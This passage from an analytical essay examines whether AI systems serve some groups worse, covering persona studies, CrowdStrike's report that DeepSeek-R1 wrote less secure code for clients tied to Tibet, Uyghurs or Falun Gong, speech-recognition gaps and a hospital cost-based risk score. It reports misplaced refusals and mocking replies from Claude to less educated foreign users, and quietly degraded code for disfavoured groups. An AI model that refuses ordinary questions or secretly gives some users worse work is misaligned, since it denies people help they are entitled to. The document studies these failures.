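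Unlike the original study, the replication by Vaugrante and colleagues let models reason before giving a final answer. It also used new biographies and different models. Most importantly, it replaced TruthfulQA with tests of common sense, arithmetic, science and logical reasoning. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, so a model imitating an uneducated speaker has an obvious wrong answer to give. An arithmetic problem is less likely to have one. The replication is therefore fairly strong evidence that these models didn't generally try less hard for uneducated users, but only weak evidence against the original claim about misconceptions.

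A model can imitate a user and still answer correctly, as one reply from Llama 3-8B shows. The user was Leroy Jackson from Memphis, who had left school after third grade, and the question was which of several options was a fiddle-playing state and came first in the alphabet. The model began with "Shucks!", called itself "a simple fella from Memphis" and correctly chose Alabama over Alaska.

### A closer look at the biographies

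Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, so a difference in models can't fully explain why they found large effects where Vaugrante and colleagues did not. They used TruthfulQA as well as science questions, and they told the models to reply with only one of the answer choices. Many of their biographies also described foreigners.

One experiment used pairs of biographies that differed in the person's education but shared the same hobbies and very similar language. The table shows the percentage of SciQ science questions that each model answered correctly.

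| Model | No biography | Educated American | Educated Iranian | Less educated American | Less educated Iranian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |

Disruption seems the best explanation for Llama 3's results. Its science score fell 21 points when the user was an educated American, almost as much as for the less educated Iranian. On TruthfulQA, all four biographies raised its score, and the less educated Iranian's raised it most, from 44.1% to 50.1%. It's hard to see why a model meant to give this user worse answers would do this. Short biographies based on those of real PhD students didn't lower Llama 3's science score, so the way the other biographies were written may matter more than who they described.

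GPT-4 shows no clear effect in the table. With a different set of biographies for less educated users, its science score fell by two or three points for Americans as well as for Iranians and Chinese. Whether an effect appears can therefore depend on how the biography is worded.

The misconceptions in TruthfulQA provide better evidence of imitation. Some of the questions were designed to exploit weaknesses in models' truthfulness. In the main experiment, GPT-4 and Llama 3 did significantly worse for less educated users on these questions but not on the others. Disruption would presumably have affected both kinds, unless answers to the trickier questions are also easier to disrupt.

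Claude, by contrast, scored about 25 points lower on science for the less educated Iranian than for the educated one, even though the two biographies were otherwise nearly the same. Refusals, which count as failures in these scores, probably account for part of the gap. Claude refused about 11% of questions from users who were both less educated and foreign, compared with 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.8% from educated foreigners.

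Some of these refusals look like safety training gone wrong. When the user's biography described a less educated Russian, Claude avoided topics related to weapons and refused to say which bombs release more of their energy as heat. Without a biography, it correctly answered nuclear bombs. It also refused to discuss drugs, nuclear power and the 9/11 attacks with some of these users. A filter for dangerous requests doesn't explain very well why it refused to say when ovulation usually occurs, partly on the grounds that the question had nothing to do with fishing, cars or folk music.

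Many of Claude's stranger replies came from imitating the user. When asked how to beat inflation, it said that it was speaking in broken English and that people in "my village" didn't worry about such things. The user's biography came directly before the question with no label, and Claude seems to have lost track of whose it was. In other replies it addressed the user by name but copied his grammar. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude's refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of them. Any of these replies would have served a person badly, whatever caused it.

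The strongest hint of a learned preference is a much smaller difference, between men and women. Poole-Dayan and colleagues made male and female versions of each PhD student's biography by changing only the name, much as Karvonen and Marks did with résumés. Averaged over three countries, Claude answered 79.5% of TruthfulQA questions correctly for men and 77.4% for women, a statistically significant gap. A common female name is no more unusual than a common male one, so disruption is an unlikely cause. But the study used only three pairs of names, and a two-point gap could come from what the model associates with those particular names rather than an aversion to women.

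The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Compared with no biography, Claude did better for the Chinese PhD students and worse for the Iranian ones. But the biographies kept the structure, grammar and typos of the originals, so the wording may have differed between countries too.

### What newer models do

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, ran a similar experiment with 1,055 programming problems. They told the model that it was assisting a developer, and varied the developer's country (Brazil, India or Spain), gender (man, woman or non-binary) and years of experience (one or seven). They compared the 18 resulting descriptions with a prompt that didn't describe the developer.

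Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the problems when the prompt included no description. Its accuracy was lower with each of the 18 descriptions, by 0.2 to 3.6 points. Only the largest decrease, for a junior non-binary Indian developer, remained significant after a correction for testing 18 descriptions at once. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, all 18 descriptions raised accuracy, by 3.4 to 5.7 points. That model failed to finish nearly a fifth of its answers, mostly on hard problems, so its figures are less certain.

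The presence of a description probably matters more than its content, since it seems unlikely that one model is biased against every kind of developer in the study and the other in favour of all of them. Gemini's average loss was about 2.2 points for junior developers and 1.1 for senior ones, possibly because it tends to write simpler code for beginners. But Gupta and colleagues had no irrelevant description for comparison, and they deliberately chose the wording that made models mention the user's background most.

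The models' responses clearly depended on who the user was. Both models often greeted developers with words like "Olá" or "Namaste", or referred to their experience. A model can therefore adjust its tone to a group without solving many fewer problems for the group's members.

Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, show how easily noise can look like bias when researchers test many groups. They collected 30.7 million programs from seven models, which they had told to take on one of 112 nationalities, 234 occupations or 20 gender labels. They then measured how much each group's average differed from the others, and compared this with what happened when they shuffled the labels at random within each programming task. The shuffled labels have no meaning, so any spread that remains is noise. Their estimate of the real spread is

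$$\sigma_{\text{excess}} = \sqrt{\max\left(0,\; \sigma_{\text{observed}}^2 - \sigma_{\text{shuffled}}^2\right)}$$

If the groups' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points with the real labels and 0.4 with shuffled ones, the excess is √(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.3 points. The researchers used this measure mainly for a score of how closely a program resembles a reference solution.

Nationality produced the largest raw differences in 12 of 14 combinations of model and test. After the correction, the typical difference was no larger than with shuffled labels. Nationality had looked important mainly because each country had fewer programs, which made the averages noisier. Occupation had a real but tiny effect on how the code was written, and the occupations with the lowest pass rates differed from one model to another. Changing the noun in a gendered description had about as much effect as changing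 the gender.

These results don't directly contradict those of Poole-Dayan and colleagues, because Eren and colleagues assigned the identity to the model instead of to the user. They also tested only code, which has fewer stereotypes to imitate than a conversation about someone's village.

Real users rarely begin by describing themselves, but their writing often reveals something about them. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, rewrote real requests for help with writing into about 191,000 versions that differed in fluency, and gave them to 34 open models. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request, though not its spelling mistakes, and the least fluent requests received noticeably worse responses than the most fluent ones. This looks like imitation, which can happen without the prompt naming a group. Some users might want this, since a person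 who writes simply may prefer a simple reply, but someone who asks for help with an application letter probably wants it to be better than their own draft.

### Insecure code for Tibet

The most widely reported experiment of this kind concerns DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. CrowdStrike told the model in the prompt that it was a code-generating assistant, and in most cases added a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of this prompt, for 30,250 responses per model. It tested the open model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app can't have affected the results.

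When the prompt had no such phrase, 19% of the code had vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe ones. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. It reports that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code.

In one example, the model had to write code that handled PayPal payments for a financial institution. The code was secure when the prompt left out the client. For a client in Tibet, the model wrote secret values directly into the code and handled users' data insecurely, and the code wasn't even valid in its programming language.

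CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about insecure code. It published its list of phrases and the general design of its tasks, but not the rate for each phrase, and no independent team appears to have repeated the coding tests. The press also reported some of its figures with too little caution.

Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, a difference of 8.2 points would arise by chance in roughly 3% of comparisons. That would be reasonable evidence if Tibet and industrial control systems had been the only combination tested, but with 120 alternatives to the baseline, chance alone could easily produce one or two increases this large. CrowdStrike's claim about Tibet in general may rest on more data, but the company doesn't say whether it corrected for the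 number of comparisons.

The Tibetan example also changes both the place and the type of system. According to The Decoder, which reported on an earlier release of the results, about 23% of responses to standard requests were insecure or faulty in tests that included industrial control systems. If 23% is the right baseline for such systems, mentioning Tibet added only about four percentage points.

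Another language model judged whether the code was secure, and it agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sample responses. Random errors by the judge would tend to hide a difference between clients rather than create one. But the judge may also have been influenced by the client's name, which could well appear in the code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that irrelevant framing strongly affects models that look for vulnerabilities. Meta's Llama 4 wrongly flagged 91% of the safe C and C++ programs with neutral wording and 57% with one positive framing. A conventional vulnerability detector wouldn't react to the client's politics. Gupta and colleagues used one and found no systematic link between a developer's background and security flaws, though they didn't test DeepSeek or politically sensitive groups.

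### Why the code might have been worse

DeepSeek-R1's refusals are easier to explain than its insecure code. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these refusals, its reasoning identified Falun Gong as a sensitive group, turned to the technical side and included a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, but the final answer was only an apology and a refusal. The model evidently had much of the ability it needed, and some learned rule about the topic overrode the plan.

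Other tests suggest that DeepSeek's models do have rules of this sort. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 with 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and 100 on topics sensitive in US politics. The model's answers differed significantly from those of other models only on the Chinese topics. A copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service showed no such difference, which is puzzling if the rule is part of the model itself. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests based on harmless claims, but only 18% of those based on factually grounded criticism of China. Neither study tested whether the models wrote worse code.

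A refusal policy doesn't directly explain why the model would write insecure code when it complies. Competing tendencies to refuse and to comply might lower the quality of its answer, but nobody has shown this for DeepSeek-R1.

A learned preference against certain groups would explain the code more directly. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow the government's line taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association made its behaviour worse in general. Researchers call such spillover from narrow training *emergent misalignment*, and it also occurred in the version of GPT-4.1 that gave incompatible accounts of itself after training on insecure code. On CrowdStrike's account, which considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, the model would have a kind of bad disposition but not a plan to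 sabotage Uyghurs. FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, drew a more sinister conclusion and linked the results to the combined threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage".

Hostility specific to Chinese politics doesn't explain the largest effect in the earlier release very well. Tom's Hardware reports a flawed-code rate of 42.1% for Islamic State projects and a refusal rate of 61%. Nearly every developer trains its models not to help that group. A model might therefore write worse code for any client it associates with danger, and the only effect of Chinese political training may have been to add Falun Gong and the Uyghurs to that category.

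The model may also be imitating its training data. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* mentions the theory that training data from some regions contain worse code, and reports that the most secure code was for the United States. But very little public code is labelled as Tibetan, and a shortage of good Tibetan programmers wouldn't explain bad code for the Islamic State or Falun Gong. A looser version seems more plausible, in which the model associates small or persecuted groups with amateurish software and writes code to match.

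Disruption also remains possible, because few coding requests mention Falun Gong. In one informal comparison, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community and another for a football fan club. The Uyghur site left its administration page open to everyone, and 35% of versions stored passwords insecurely. The flaws in the fan club's site were much less severe. However, the Uyghur request was written to contain many sensitive terms at once, and the two requests differ in how ordinary they are as well as in their politics.

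### Controls that would tell the explanations apart

These experiments would benefit most from adding a control description that is as unusual as the group description but unrelated to any group. For Alexei, the Russian villager in one biography, the control could be a text of the same length about a user who collects broken umbrellas and names them after composers. Researchers can check that the two texts are equally unusual by comparing the probabilities a base model assigns to them. They should also write several versions of each, so that no result depends on a single phrase.

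Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with no description, 85% for the umbrella collector and 78% for the villager. Its accuracy falls 5 points for the umbrella collector and 12 for the villager. As a rough estimate, disruption accounts for 5 of the villager's 12 points and something about the villager accounts for the other 7. Researchers should then count refusals separately. If the model refuses 4% more of the villager's questions than of the umbrella collector's, and would have answered them all correctly, wrong answers account for only 3 of those 7 points.

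Further changes to the prompt can separate the other explanations. The table shows whether I would expect the drop to remain under each.

| Change to the prompt | Preference against the group | Imitation | Misplaced refusal | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the group with an equally unusual, irrelevant description | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Remains |
| Keep the group's name, but make someone else the client | Disappears or reverses | Shrinks | Remains | Remains |
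| Say that the description is of the user, and ask for the model's usual style | Remains | Shrinks | Remains | Remains |
| State that the request is harmless and permitted | Remains | Remains | Shrinks | Remains |

Changing the client is particularly informative for DeepSeek-R1. Researchers could request the same software for Falun Gong and for a government office that monitors the movement. If the model is biased against Falun Gong, the office should get secure code, but if the name alone triggers a filter or a bad association, both clients should get worse code. Emergent misalignment of the kind CrowdStrike suggests would look more like the second result.

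The table relies on assumptions that could fail. An instruction to use the usual style may also make a model more careful in general, and a model with a real aversion to a group might stop holding back once told that helping is allowed. Researchers can partly check for this by adding the same instructions when the user is the umbrella collector. If accuracy rises equally for both users, the instruction's effect isn't specific to the villager.

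Tibet could be compared with a place that is similarly remote but less politically sensitive in China, such as Bhutan. CrowdStrike may already have some of the data, since its phrases included healthcare providers, a laboratory studying coronaviruses and companies tracking either "Chinese hackers" or "malicious hackers". The rates for all 121 versions would show whether politically sensitive phrases stand out from others that are equally rare. Shuffling the labels, as Eren and colleagues did, would show how large the biggest difference would be by chance alone.

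Because DeepSeek-R1 is open, researchers can also change how it works internally. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature that the paper associates with alignment to the Chinese government, and tested its effect on answers to 30 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet. Researchers could switch this feature off and repeat the coding tasks. If the code for Tibetan clients became as secure as the code for Bhutanese ones, without the model receiving any new information about security, political training would be the likely cause of the original difference. If the code stayed as insecure as before, the feature would probably not be responsible, and an ordinary reaction to an odd prompt would be a more plausible explanation.

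## Audits of deployed systems with a measurable outcome

DeepSeek-R1's insecure code is hard to explain partly because outsiders don't know what its developers rewarded during training. A system's failures are easier to explain when auditors know its objective and can compare its output with an outside record, such as what a person actually said or how ill they were. Two audits of older commercial systems could do this. One found that speech recognisers lacked an ability, and the other found that a hospital risk score had the wrong objective, though later work has complicated both findings.

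### Transcribing Black and White speakers

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans. They matched 2,141 short clips from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length, and compared the machines' transcripts with those of human experts. Their measure was the *word error rate*,

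$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of words the machine replaced, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words the person spoke. If someone says "she can scoop these things" and the machine writes "she can soup these", it has replaced one word and left out another, so the error rate is 2/5, or 0.4.

The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers. Microsoft's system did best overall, with 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's did worst, with 0.45 and 0.23. If a transcript is useless once more than half the words are wrong, the systems produced useless transcripts for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the White speakers'.

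These recognisers generally combined an acoustic model, trained on audio, which worked out which words the sounds might be, with a language model, trained on text, which helped to choose between them. Koenecke and colleagues found little wrong with the language models. The systems' vocabularies covered 98 to 99% of the words that either group used. The companies' language models were secret, but public ones such as GPT-2 predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better on average than the white speakers'. However, the public models gave a much lower probability to "he a pastor", a normal construction in African American English, than to "he's a pastor".

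The researchers then found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and White speakers of the same gender and about the same age had both said. The error rate on these phrases, averaged over the five systems, was 0.19 for Black speakers and 0.10 for White speakers. The words were identical, so the difference had to come from the sound. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models caused the gap, probably because the companies had trained them on too little audio from Black speakers. This is a failure of group-specific competence, since nothing suggests that the recognisers could have transcribed these speakers more accurately than they did.

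### Voices and tape recorders

The identical-phrase test keeps the words fixed, but the recording can still vary along with the speaker's voice. The highest error rates came from Princeville, a mostly Black town in North Carolina, where the interviewers had used cassettes instead of the digital recorders they used at all the other sites.

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, found that recording quality matters a great deal. Whisper, a newer recogniser from OpenAI, had an error rate of 56% on the Princeville interviews but 29.31% on 316 utterances by residents of the same town in a professionally recorded documentary. Poor recordings therefore probably caused some of the errors that had seemed to come from the dialect, although the film-makers may also have chosen people who speak clearly.

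Cassettes can't explain the whole gap. Koenecke and colleagues' interviews from Washington, DC, were digital, yet their median error rate was 0.31, compared with 0.18 and 0.15 at the two California sites with White speakers. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, because all their speakers came from the Pacific Northwest and said words from the same list under the same recording conditions. Four commercial recognisers had an average error rate of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for White speakers.

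Each group had only four speakers, so the size of this gap is very uncertain, and IBM's system had a 21% error rate for both groups. The tests also date from 2022. But they support the view that pronunciation alone can cause a difference, as do the higher average error rates for Mexican American speakers (23%) and members of the Yakama community (21%).

### A risk score that predicted costs

American hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to those with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one widely used score with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They had the score's inputs and outputs and knew what its developers had trained it to predict. They also had the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could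 check how ill people with a given score were.

Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients on average (4.8 compared with 3.8), so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

The developers had trained the score to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did this about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Even a perfect prediction of costs would therefore have underestimated how ill Black patients were, so more data and a more accurate model, the obvious remedy for the speech recognisers, wouldn't have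 helped.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors on the hospital's data, using the same method each time and changing only the outcome to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the predictor was trained to predict total cost, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions. None of the predictors used race as an input. The hospital's records evidently contained enough information to find many sick Black patients whom the cost predictor ranked too low.

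The cost predictor is competent but has the wrong objective, at least if the aim is to find the sickest patients. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money might disagree, because the patients the predictor put in the top group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the group chosen by chronic conditions. Whether the objective is wrong depends on whose interest the score is supposed to serve, as it does when members of a group want different things.

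The hospital also asked doctors to review patients with fairly high scores, but this corrected very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores.

### What the auditors could hold fixed

| | Speech recognisers | Hospital risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Transcribing speech, clear from the product's purpose | Predicting next year's costs, known from the developers' training target |
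| Record of the group's interest | Transcripts by human experts | Diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs |
| What stayed the same | The words | The patient records and training method |
| What changed | The speaker | The outcome to predict |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goals from how well it pursues them. Someone who saw only the hospital's scores and its patients' diagnoses would have noticed that the score underestimated illness in Black patients, and might well have blamed a lack of data about them. Obermeyer and colleagues could reject this explanation because they knew the score was designed to predict cost and had the cost data to check its predictions.

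A record of the group's interest can be imperfect too. In an example from Li and colleagues, a speaker says "on the on the rise" and a speech recogniser transcribes this as "on the rise". That counts as two errors in five words, although most people would prefer the shorter version. Counting chronic conditions has a similar weakness, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If this is more common among Black patients, the true difference in illness at equal scores was even larger than measured.

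Auditors can also isolate one component in newer systems that pass a transcript to another model. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that rates how well tutors talk to their students. On human transcripts, Black tutors showed higher-quality teaching talk than White tutors, but this advantage wasn't evident on machine transcripts. Replacing the transcript changed the result, so the speech recogniser caused at least part of the difference. Someone who saw only the final ratings might have attributed them to prejudice in the rating model.

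A chatbot is harder to analyze this way because its developers usually train it in several stages, and its objective isn't a single variable that researchers can replace. But when developers train it on people's ratings, they also use a convenient substitute for what users need, much as the hospital score used costs. If the raters can't tell good medical advice for members of G from bad, a model could become very good at earning high ratings while advising G badly.

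### Newer speech models

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 to see whether larger and more general models had closed the gap between standard accents and others. The systems included two recent ones, Alibaba's Qwen-Audio and NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, that connect audio to a large language model. The study used eight datasets, mostly of people who speak English as a second language, and compared a standard US or British accent with whichever accent had the highest average error rate.

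Every dataset showed a gap in error rates between groups of speakers. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British speakers, to 26 points, between Vietnamese and mainstream US speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. In one dataset, everyone reads the same paragraph, so different words can't explain the gap there. In another, a Qwen model did best of the 16 systems on Vietnamese-accented English, but its error rate was still 10 points higher than for mainstream US speech.

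The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. With only 16 systems, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate improvement in the others. But later systems clearly did not reliably do better. On one set of sentences, the error rate for people whose first language is Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda, rose by 65 points from a version of Whisper to Meta's MMS, a model built to cover more than 1,000 languages. When a later system did worse than an earlier one on those sentences, the error rate rose by an average of 14.1 points for Nkore speakers and 2.7 for mainstream US speakers.

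Metzger and colleagues blame the way developers test their models. In the technical reports for these systems, only 12 of 61 evaluations used a dataset designed to include a variety of accents, while mainstream US English was never left out. A developer will therefore quickly notice if a new model gets worse at mainstream US English, but may unknowingly release one that has become much worse for Nkore speakers. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't change how anyone tested or trained a model, so their audit can't isolate the cause as clearly as the hospital experiment did. It does show that a generally more capable recogniser can be less competent for a particular group.

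### Does the intent belong to the system or its makers?

A speech recogniser trained on too few Black speakers lacks the ability to transcribe their speech well, but its developers chose the training data. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) reports that training a recogniser further on clips selected by a dialect classifier reduced its relative disparity against African American English by 38.9%. Developers therefore control at least part of the gap. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) cites research that describes developers as "language managers", who often enforce standard norms while overlooking dialect-specific errors.

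Whether this counts as bad intent depends on the standard. The companies would probably fail the Codex test if we applied it to them instead of their models, because they could have collected more recordings and surely knew that Black customers want accurate transcripts. But if they were only saving money, they had no discriminatory purpose under *Feeney*. A company that tries to improve accuracy for Black speakers may also not succeed. When Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on interviews with Black speakers, its average error rate on similar interviews fell from 34.35% to 27.15%, but on the Princeville documentary it rose from 29.31% to 82.07%.

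The makers of the hospital score had a good reason to predict costs, because the programme was partly meant to reduce them. Costs were also the industry's usual measure, so it is hard to infer a motive from one company's choice. In *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin argues that such tools perpetuate inequality because the people who design and adopt them "are not thinking carefully about systemic racism". *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the data scientists may not have realised how unequal access to care would affect a prediction based on costs. On this view, the score had the wrong objective because its makers lacked competence, and nobody needed to wish Black patients harm.

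The makers' response to learning of the bias is better evidence of their intent than their original choice. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a replacement. Predicting a combination of costs and health reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Chicago Booth is the business school where one of the auditors worked at the time of the audit, and a company facing bad publicity has reasons to cooperate whatever its motives. Still, a well-meaning but mistaken developer would behave this way. Ignorance will be a weaker excuse in future, because *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for detecting a misleading outcome, such as cost, from the records of about 1,000 patients.

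Some of the responsibility may lie with people who never worked on the score. Benjamin objects to saying that Black patients "cost less" and says that they are valued less. The costs partly depend on how doctors and hospitals treated them. In a trial that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, Black patients accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. That could reflect prejudice among other doctors, poor communication or patients' well-founded distrust. If prejudice is part of the reason, the score passed on its effects even though neither the software nor its makers were hostile. Predicting illness instead of cost would get more Black patients into the programme, but it wouldn't change how doctors treat them once they are there.
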